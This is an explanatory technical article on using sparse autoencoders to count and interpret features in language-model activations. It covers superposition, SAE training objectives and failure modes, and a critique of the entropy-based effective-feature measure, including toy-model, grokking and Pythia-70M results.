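# Measuring effective dimensionality and feature meaning in language models with sparse autoencoders, and how training quality distorts the results

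## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a language model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions from a big learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, use SAEs to count how many distinct properties of the text a language model's layer represents. They also judge what each dictionary entry means by looking at the inputs that activate it. Both methods measure the SAE directly and the language model only indirectly, so a poorly trained SAE can give a wrong count or a misleading meaning even when the language model is normal.

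*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) set out the theory behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. Within a year, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries trained on GPT-4's activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) listed thirteen variants of the basic design.

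### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Here, an activation means the vector at one place in the network for one token. Gao and colleagues used activations from the residual stream, while Bricken and colleagues used activations from the MLP, the block of neurons inside each layer.

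Interpreting an activation vector one coordinate at a time mostly fails. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it changes the coordinates without changing the model's behavior.

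So researchers look for directions instead. The working assumption is that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. A feature can be a very complicated function of the text, since only the step from feature strengths to activation vector has to be linear. One argument for expecting linearity is that the next layer can then pick out any feature with a single weighted sum.

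That features are directions is still an assumption, and "feature" itself is somewhat hard to define. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and leaned towards a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, which they admitted is a bit circular. The assumption also fits some known cases poorly. For example, some models appear to represent the days of the week in a circle rather than as individual directions.

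A layer with $n$ dimensions can represent at most $n$ features if every feature needs a direction orthogonal to all the others. In superposition, the model represents more than $n$ features by using directions that are not orthogonal. The number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $n$, so a high-dimensional layer has room for many more features. The overlap between directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too. Interference is a small problem if features are sparse (each one absent from most inputs), because two overlapping features are then seldom active together.

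Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed this in a toy network. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Researchers are still working out the theory of this toy model. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on its reconstruction error for power activation functions, which are tight when features are very sparse. It is less clear how far the toy model's behavior carries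 over to real language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers and produces a code $\mathbf{z}$ with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$ and nearly all of the code is zero. Then it rebuilds the activation from the code. In the standard form of Bricken and colleagues:

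$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ adds up these directions, each weighted by its entry in the code. A latent is one entry of the code together with its decoder direction. Latents should be distinguished from "features", because a latent is part of the SAE and may not match anything the model represents.

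The third line is the loss that training minimises. It adds the squared reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations times a coefficient $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ gives few active latents and a rough reconstruction, while a small $\lambda$ gives more active latents and a closer reconstruction. The SAE could make the penalty almost zero without becoming any sparser, by making every $z_i$ tiny and every decoder column long to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder column at length one.

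Recovering $m$ numbers from $n$ numbers is impossible when $m > n$, unless the $m$ numbers are sparse. With sparsity, the problem is compressed sensing, which is well studied and NP-hard in its exact form. An SAE solves it only crudely, using one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues thought this was partly an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

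### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case that shows all this has two dimensions and three features. Take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \mathbf{d}_3 = (-1, 0)$$

Exactly one of the three features is active on each token, and each is active equally often. The active feature has a positive strength $a$ that varies from token to token, with the same distribution for all three features, so the activations lie on three spokes, one for each feature.

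Covariance analysis, such as principal component analysis, measures how many directions the data vary along, and by how much. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) works through this triangle. The matrix of dot products between the three vectors has 1 on the diagonal and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are $\tfrac{3}{2}$, $\tfrac{3}{2}$ and 0. For the spokes, that means the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for $a = 1$. The analysis therefore finds two dimensions of equal weight. It can't find three, since the data have only two coordinates, and it can't identify the directions of the spokes, since the variance doesn't favor any axis.

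An SAE with three latents can recover them if its decoder columns are $\mathbf{d}_1, \mathbf{d}_2, \mathbf{d}_3$, its encoder rows are the same vectors and its biases are zero. When only feature 1 is active, with strength $a$, the three dot products are $a$, $-\tfrac{a}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{a}{2}$. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so the code is $(a, 0, 0)$ and the decoder returns $a\,\mathbf{d}_1$ exactly.

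Why that code, though? The zero eigenvalue belongs to the vector $(1, 1, 1)$, which is to say that the three directions sum to zero. Add any constant $c$ to all three coefficients and the activation doesn't move:

$$(a + c)\,\mathbf{d}_1 + c\,\mathbf{d}_2 + c\,\mathbf{d}_3 = a\,\mathbf{d}_1$$

Infinitely many codes therefore reconstruct the same activation perfectly, so squared error can't be used to choose among them. Sparsity selects the code with $c = 0$, which is the only one with a single active latent and also has the smallest sum of absolute values.

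This approach depends on the features being sparse. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is $(1, 0)$, the encoder gives each of them $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If all three are equally active, the activation is the zero vector, so no method can detect that any feature was active.

Two and three are both correct answers for this plane, because the space has two dimensions and the model uses three directions in it. Ivanov and colleagues would add that a dictionary of separate vectors lists the three directions but omits how they are arranged. Their triangle represents rock, paper and scissors, and the model may use that arrangement as information.

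### How SAEs enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty does its job but has a side effect. Hold the decoder fixed, give the SAE a feature of strength 1, and set $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1 - z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is the illustration that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give of shrinkage: the penalty charges for how strongly a latent is active as well as for whether it is, so every activation comes out too small. Much of the design work since has gone into separating the two. The five mechanisms in common use are:

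- ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes negative values and charges for total activation, which pushes weak latents down to zero.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, zeroes the rest, and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest $n \times k$ values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that only the average per token is fixed.
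- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes a latent below a learned threshold, leaves it untouched above, and penalises the number of active latents.
- Gated SAEs use one path to decide which latents are on and another to estimate how strongly, and apply the L1 penalty to the on/off path alone.

These SAE types are closely related. A Gated SAE whose two paths share weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE trained with a different loss. After training a BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, the average across batches of the smallest activation kept in each. This turns it into a JumpReLU SAE, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE.

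The choice of rule matters for counting features because each rule builds in an assumption about the data. Using TopK means assuming that every token has the same number of active features. *Priors in Time* (2025) states formally that BatchTopK constrains only the mean number per token. In Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The beginning-of-text marker was among the tokens with the fewest. This range is a strong hint that a fixed $k$ is wrong for most tokens, but it doesn't establish that the varying counts are right.

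### Measures of fit

Width is the number of latents in the dictionary, written $m$ above. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In the plane it is 1.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, or equivalently by the error of always guessing the mean:

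$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

A squared error of zero means the reconstruction is perfect. Squared error doesn't distinguish a wrong direction from a wrong length. In the shrinkage example, the SAE's reconstruction has exactly the right direction, but its squared error is still a quarter of the activation's squared length.

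Loss recovered asks what the error does to the language model. Replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model carry on, and measure how well it predicts the next token. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means no damage. High scores are easier to get than they sound, since zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model so thoroughly that almost anything looks good beside it. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%. Yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. For this reason some papers report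 the plain increase in loss instead.

Dead latents are those that never, or almost never, activate. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it hadn't activated for 10 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the JumpReLU paper, counted it as dead if it activated on fewer than one token in ten million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to model the leftover reconstruction error. Width alone is therefore a poor measure of how many latents an SAE uses.

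None of these numbers is proof that the latents are the model's features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly, with one latent per activation, and explain nothing. They call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

### Three ways training fails

An SAE underfits when it fails to capture structure in the activations. In the plane, an SAE with no biases and with latents only along $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ returns zero whenever feature 3 is active. Its FVU is one third, and counting its latents gives two features instead of three.

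An SAE overfits when it uses latents to fit noise or to divide real structure arbitrarily. Suppose the activations scatter a little around each spoke. Six latents can then cover each of the three spokes with two nearly identical directions. This gives a count of six, and the error drops slightly because the extra latents fit some of the scatter.

An SAE has poor feature selection when it reconstructs activations well but its latents are mixtures of features or by-products of its training objective. For example, four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, even though only the left one matches a feature. This dictionary is less sparse than the true one, with an L0 of 5/3 rather than 1, so its L1 penalty would be higher. But under TopK training with $k = 2$, both dictionaries reach zero loss, so the objective does not favor the true one.

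A measurement taken from an SAE inherits these failures because it is computed from the code $\mathbf{z}$, which depends on the trained SAE as much as on the model. This applies both to a count of effective features, which weighs latents by their share of total activation, and to a description of what a latent responds to. For example, someone who inspects the latent pointing up will see what looks like a clean response to feature 1, but will miss that a quarter of that feature's squared length sits in the latent pointing right. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the effective-feature count, notes that spurious latents can inflate it, poor reconstruction can lower it, and a different initialisation or training procedure may give a different number for the same network. FVU does not reliably reveal these problems. In the plane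 example, it is high for the SAE with two latents but low for those with four and six.

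## How are effective features counted from autoencoder activations?

The simplest way to count a layer's features is to count the SAE latents that ever activate. This counts a latent that activates once in a million tokens the same as one that activates in every sentence, so the total keeps growing as researchers run more text. Bereska and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) instead weight each latent by its share of the SAE's total activation.

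### From activations to a count

The calculation starts by running $S$ tokens through the language model and the SAE. Add up each latent's activation over all the tokens, then divide by the total for all $m$ latents. If $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $s$, its share is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{S} |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{s=1}^{S} |z_{j,s}|}$$

The shares sum to one, so they have the form of a probability distribution, and they have a Shannon entropy, which is higher the more evenly the total is spread. The exponential of the entropy is the number of effective features, $F$. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer, $N$, gives the superposition ratio, $\psi$:

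$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

In the plane with three directions at 120 degrees, the correct SAE has three latents, each with a third of the activation. The entropy is $\log 3$, so $F = 3$ and $\psi = 1.5$.

$F$ lies between 1, when one latent has all the activation, and the number of latents, when they all have equal shares. It depends on the text as well as the model. If feature 3 in the plane becomes rarer and its latent's share drops to 10%, while the other two have 45% each, $F$ falls to 2.58, although the model still uses three directions. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most of the 1,000 rarely activate.

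A latent's share depends on both how often it activates and how strongly. A latent that activates on 1% of tokens at strength 10 has the same share as one that activates on 10% of tokens at strength 1. Shares therefore depend on the scale of each latent, which is another reason to fix every decoder column at length one. Bereska and colleagues instead used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, so that neither can change length without the other.

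They measured activations and not decoder weights because a dead latent can have a large weight vector without ever being used.

### Hill numbers

Ecologists faced the same problem when counting species. A forest with one dominant tree species and three rare ones has four species, but in a sense it is less diverse than a forest with four equally common species. Hill numbers, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, are a family of counts that differ in how much weight they give to rare species:

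$${}^{q}D = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ sets how heavily the count weights larger shares. Order 0 counts every feature with a nonzero share. The formula divides by zero at $q = 1$, so order 1 is defined as the limit, $e^{H(p)}$, which is $F$. Order 2 is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, the participation ratio of the shares. All three agree when the nonzero shares are equal, and otherwise the count falls as the order rises.

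| Shares of total activation | Order 0 | Order 1 ($F$) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 10 equal latents with 90%, 1,000 equal latents with 10% | 1,010 | 21.9 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 equal latents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 equal latents with 50%, one latent with 50% | 1,001 | 63.2 | 4.0 |

In the second row, a long tail of weak latents raises $F$ from 10 to about 22 but barely changes the order-2 value. The choice of order therefore depends partly on how far one trusts weak latents.

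The last two rows show that $F$ can fall sharply when the SAE gains a latent. One extra latent with half of the total activation cuts $F$ from 1,000 to 63, even though all of the original 1,000 latents remain. Bereska and colleagues justify entropy partly by saying that adding a feature with positive probability always increases the count, which is true if all the shares stay equal but not in general. A latent that activates on nearly every token could cause such a drop. The SAEs of Bereska and colleagues may be especially prone to this because they have no decoder bias, so any constant offset in the activations must come from latents that are almost always active.

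The other properties on the list are continuity, a maximum at equal shares, additivity for independent sets of features, and a connection to optimal coding. The order-2 count also has the first three, because its logarithm, the Rényi entropy of order 2, is continuous, largest at equal shares and additive, so of these properties only the connection to optimal coding favors order 1.

### Effective rank and participation ratio

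Researchers who want a count of dimensions without training an SAE can apply the same formulas to the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvalues $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$ are the variances along the principal components. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $q_i = \mu_i / \sum_j \mu_j$, and then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

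Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli introduced effective rank in 2007. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) explains that it is used because a covariance matrix can have full rank while most of its eigenvalues are negligible. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes a similar measure, the participation ratio, as a softer version of the rank. If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio equals $n$, and shrinking one of those $n$ eigenvalues lowers it to between $n - 1$ and $n$.

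Neither measure can exceed $N$, the number of dimensions in the layer, because the layer's $N \times N$ covariance matrix has at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues, and the exponential of the entropy of $N$ shares is at most $N$. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that effective rank reaches its maximum, the ordinary rank, when all the nonzero values are equal. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank. For the three directions in the plane, both measures equal 2.

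Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point about principal component analysis, factor analysis and conventional independent component analysis, all of which return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. It applies to the usual measure of capacity in toy models too. That measure gives each feature a fraction of a dimension, according to how much its direction overlaps with the others:

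$$C_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle \mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j \rangle^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the toy network. Each of the three directions in the triangle has a fraction of $\tfrac{2}{3}$, and the fractions add up to 2. The fractions measure how the features share the available dimensions, while $F$ counts the latents that share them. Shi and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same quantity.

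An SAE avoids the limit because it can have more latents than the layer has dimensions. Bereska and colleagues also tried an eigenvalue analysis of which latents activate together, to avoid counting one feature several times, but gave it up because they said the covariance matrix would have rank at most $N$. That bound holds for the activations and for the encoder's output before the ReLU, but not after the ReLU. In the example in the plane, the codes are $(a, 0, 0)$, $(0, a, 0)$ and $(0, 0, a)$. Averaging the products of their entries, as in the matrix that Bereska and colleagues write down, gives a diagonal matrix with three equal nonzero entries, so its rank is 3 even though the layer has two dimensions.

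An eigenvalue count of the codes is possible and would have an advantage over $F$. Two latents that always activate together in the same proportion add only one nonzero eigenvalue, but $F$ counts them as two.

A gap between $F$ and effective rank is not always evidence of superposition, because the two also weight activation strength differently: $F$ uses the strengths themselves, while effective rank is based on covariance, which uses their squares. Suppose two orthogonal features are equally frequent and never active together, with strengths 1 and 3. Their shares of total activation are 25% and 75%, which gives $F = 1.75$. Their shares of squared activation are 10% and 90%, which gives an effective rank of 1.38.

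### Does F count neurons?

Bereska and colleagues use Shannon's source coding theorem to interpret $F$ as the minimum number of neurons needed to carry the features without interference. Under this interpretation, a layer with $\psi = 2$ simulates twice as many neurons as it has, and compression starts to lose information at $\psi = 1$.

The source coding theorem sets the minimum average code length for symbols drawn independently from the distribution $p$. A lossless code needs at least $H(p)$ units of information per symbol on average, and a good code can come arbitrarily close to that. The exponential of $H(p)$ is the number of equally likely symbols that would need the same code length. This number is an alphabet size, and the theorem doesn't convert it into a number of neurons. For example, naming one of 1,000 equally likely symbols takes about 10 bits, which ten on/off neurons could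 carry.

Real neurons carry more than one bit. Shi and colleagues explain that if each of $N$ coordinates lies between $-R$ and $R$ and can be read to a resolution of $\delta$, the layer can distinguish at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^N$ states. With unlimited precision, the number of neurons alone doesn't limit the number of states. Concluding that $F$ symbols need $F$ neurons requires assuming that each symbol has its own neuron, which isn't part of the theorem.

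The interpretation also fails in small cases. Bereska and colleagues write that "using fewer than F neurons guarantees interference". Three feature directions in the plane ($F = 3$, $N = 2$) do overlap, but if only one feature is active at a time, the ReLU removes the overlap and the SAE recovers every strength exactly. No information is lost, even though the compression ratio is 1.5.

$F$ neurons aren't always enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction either. Four independent features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $F = 2.56$, but even three neurons can't hold four orthogonal directions, however rarely three of the features appear. The number of neurons needed is the order-0 count, which is 4.

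The shares also don't show which latents are active together. If 10 of 1,000 features are active on each token, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible combinations, and specifying one takes about 78 bits. If only one feature is active on each token, specifying it takes about 10 bits. With equal shares, $F$ is 1,000 in both cases, but the width a layer needs depends strongly on the number of active features. According to results reviewed by Shi and colleagues, recovering $k$ active features out of $d$ with one fixed linear map requires a width that grows nearly as $k^2$, while a decoder that solves a sparse optimization problem for each input can work with a width of order $k \log(d/k)$. The minimum width depends on $k$, the decoder and the error allowed, none of which can be calculated from $p$.

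If $\psi > 1$, the SAE uses more latents than the layer has dimensions, because $F$ can't exceed the number of latents in use. The decoder directions of those latents therefore can't all be orthogonal. But $\psi \leq 1$ doesn't rule out superposition. The four features above, in a layer with three neurons, are in superposition even though $\psi = 0.85$. In either case, the conclusion applies to the SAE's directions, not necessarily the model's.

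In their discussion of limitations, Bereska and colleagues more carefully call the measure a proxy for representational complexity and compare it to the effective size of an alphabet. That description seems right. $F$ measures how evenly an SAE spreads its activation over its latents, and it is useful if that evenness reflects a real property of the language model.

### What the L1 penalty does to the shares

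Bereska and colleagues argue that a latent's share of total activation should reflect its importance because of the L1 penalty. Every unit of activation adds to the SAE's training loss, so each latent should be active only as strongly as its contribution to the reconstruction justifies.

This can be checked by working out the best activation for one latent. Hold the dictionary and all the other latents fixed. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained, and let $\mathbf{d}$ be the latent's decoder direction, with length one. The loss is

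$$\|\mathbf{r} - z\,\mathbf{d}\|_2^2 + \lambda z = \|\mathbf{r}\|_2^2 - 2z\,\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{r} + z^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \geq 0$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives $2z - 2\,\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{r} + \lambda = 0$. So the best activation is

$$z = \mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{r} - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. The term $\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{r}$ is the correlation between the latent's direction and the residual, and the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from it.

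Equation 10 in the appendix of Bereska and colleagues' paper instead gives the activation as the absolute value of the same correlation divided by $\lambda$, which appears to be an error. For a correlation of 1 and their usual penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, equation 10 gives 10, while the derivation above gives 0.95. As the penalty goes to zero, the activation should approach the correlation, but in equation 10 it goes to infinity. The equation also never sets a weakly correlated latent to zero, though doing so is the main purpose of an L1 penalty.

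The error distorts $F$ because subtracting $\lambda/2$ takes proportionally more from weak latents than from strong ones. A factor common to every latent would cancel when the shares are calculated. Suppose two orthogonal features are equally frequent and never active together, with strengths 1 and 0.2. Without a penalty, $F$ is 1.57. For the same model and dictionary, $\lambda = 0.2$ lowers the activations to 0.9 and 0.1, and $F$ falls to 1.38. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the weak latent no longer activates and $F$ is 1.

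A trained SAE's encoder only approximates this optimum, but the shrinkage still occurs in practice. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, then kept the same latents active on each input and readjusted only their strengths to improve the reconstruction. The strengths rose by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and fell by 0.05% in a TopK SAE with about the same L0. The error in the count depends on how unevenly the latents shrink, so it isn't simply 22.5%. If every latent shrank by the same proportion, $F$ would not change.

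Bereska and colleagues say their framework could also use TopK and other designs. The formula for $F$ works for any SAE, and TopK avoids the shrinkage. But TopK doesn't penalize activation strength, so the budget argument doesn't apply to it. Its shares need another justification. One possibility is that when latents' directions have unit length, their activation strengths measure how much each adds to the reconstruction.

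### Testing the count on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on Elhage and colleagues' toy network, whose features are known. They trained 100 such networks to compress 20 features into 5 neurons, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Sparsity, the share of the time a feature is absent, ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% across the networks. For each network, they collected 10,000 activation vectors and trained an SAE with 40 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

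Bereska and colleagues took the reference values from each toy network's own weight matrix $W$. The diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ show how well each feature is represented, and the off-diagonal entries show how much the features overlap. The entropy measure and a simpler measure, the sum of squared weights divided by the number of neurons, both correlated with the reference values at $r = 0.99$ when applied directly to the toy network's weights. The entropy measure still correlated at $r = 0.94$ when applied to the SAE's activations. The simpler measure failed when applied to the SAE's weights, giving values from 0.1 to 0.7 where they expected 1 to 4.

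The value of 0.94 is good evidence that the SAE preserves information about superposition. When a toy network represents more features, $F$ measured through the SAE usually goes up. This held across most of the SAE settings tested, but failed at extreme penalties and with very large dictionaries.

The correlation of 0.99 doesn't show that $F$ is the right number. Correlation ignores scale, so a measure that was always double the correct value would have $r = 1$. Bereska and colleagues rejected the simpler measure partly because its scale was wrong, so $F$ should be judged on scale too. The reference is also a summary of the weights, not an independent count of how many of the 20 features the network can read back, so the 0.99 mostly shows that different summaries of the same matrix agree.

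The 100 networks had the same size and importance weights and differed mainly in sparsity, so any SAE statistic that rises steadily with sparsity would correlate well with the reference. A harder test would hold sparsity fixed, vary the number of features the network represents in another way, and check whether $F$ changes with it.

Very sparse toy networks are also difficult to train. Bal trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 neurons, so every feature could have its own dimension and there was no reason for superposition. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features shared dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% did at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, none did. Training takes longer at high sparsity because each feature appears in few batches. Bereska and colleagues report training their networks to convergence, but they include sparsities up to 0.999, where this problem should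 be worse. An undertrained network does have overlapping directions, so a high $F$ would describe it correctly, but it would be a mistake to attribute the overlap to limited space.

### Dropout, compiled programs and grokking

Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure to several networks whose true features they didn't know. They call these findings preliminary, and the evidence behind them varies.

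Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Bereska and colleagues tested its effect on $F$ by training small networks on three parity tasks, which involve deciding whether the sum of four bits is odd or even. $F$ fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%, and narrow networks lost more than wide ones. One might have expected $F$ to rise, because Marshall and Kirchner had found that dropout makes individual neurons respond to more features, since each feature has to be spread over several neurons to withstand the loss of some. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these redundant copies use up space, which leaves room for fewer features. That is plausible, but accuracy fell along with $F$, so the networks with heavy dropout may simply have learned less of the task.

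The second application uses Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program reverses a sequence and the other sorts it. The compiled transformers were compressed into fewer and fewer dimensions. The measure gave 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, although the compiled reversal program has 45 dimensions. As the number of dimensions fell towards these values, $\psi$ rose from about 0.3 to 1. Further compression reduced $F$ along with $N$, and then the programs stopped working. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks gave the same counts.

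This is the best evidence that $F$ can be meaningful as an absolute number, because the programs started to fail at about the width the count indicated. Bereska and colleagues attribute the lack of superposition to a lack of sparsity, since the programs use most of their features on every input and any overlap would cause errors. But the experiment doesn't test $F$'s ability to exceed $N$, which is what sets it apart from effective rank. A measure that can never exceed $N$ would also have tracked the width at which the programs started to fail. The result also can't show on its own that there was no superposition, because directions can overlap even when $\psi \leq 1$ if the shares are unequal.

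The third application concerns grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to generalize. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of all possible pairs, and measured $F$ at 100 checkpoints. $F$ dropped sharply when the network began to generalize. Over the whole run, $F$ correlated at $r = 0.908$ with the local learning coefficient, an estimate from singular learning theory of how complex the network's current solution is.

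The sharp drop is more interesting than the correlation. All 100 checkpoints come from one training run, and neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same network, so they aren't independent observations and the reported $p < 0.001$ overstates the evidence. Two quantities that both decline during a run will correlate strongly even if they are barely related. Repeating the run with other seeds would show whether the drop reliably coincides with generalization.

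Adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) raised $F$ in wide image classifiers on easy tasks and lowered it in narrow ones on hard tasks. Shi and colleagues contrast this with Gorton and Lewis's result, in which their own measure of features per dimension fell under adversarial training in toy models. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how much superposition explains adversarial vulnerability in deep networks generally.

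### Pythia-70M

The only language model trained on ordinary text in the study is Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained on it, with 32,768 latents for each 512-dimensional activation. They ran 20,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and found that $F$ had leveled off by then. More text would not have changed the count much for those SAEs, but other SAEs might have given a different one.

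The MLP outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention. Across layers, $F$ rose early, fell in the middle and rose again before the end. Bereska and colleagues compare this pattern with studies of intrinsic dimension, which also find a peak in the early to middle layers. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which activations lie. The comparison depends on the SAEs fitting equally well at every site.

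The paper gives two different effective feature counts for MLP 1, the layer with the highest count. According to the main text, about 21,000 latents activate, and the entropy measure reduces these to 5,600 effective features. A figure caption gives a peak of 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. With 512 dimensions, 5,600 features give $\psi \approx 11$ and 10,000 give $\psi \approx 20$. The main text also gives a compression of 20 times for MLP 1, which matches the caption but not the 5,600 in the same section.

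Bereska and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two numbers may come from different versions of the analysis, but that is a guess. By either number, the SAE spreads its activation over far more latents than the layer's 512 dimensions. The count is still uncertain by almost a factor of two, even with the model, SAEs and formula fixed.

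## How many of the features change what the model outputs?

The effective-feature count $F$ comes from activations alone, so it doesn't measure whether the language model uses what the latents detect. A latent can fire (activate) on many tokens without affecting the next-token prediction if the later layers are insensitive to its direction.

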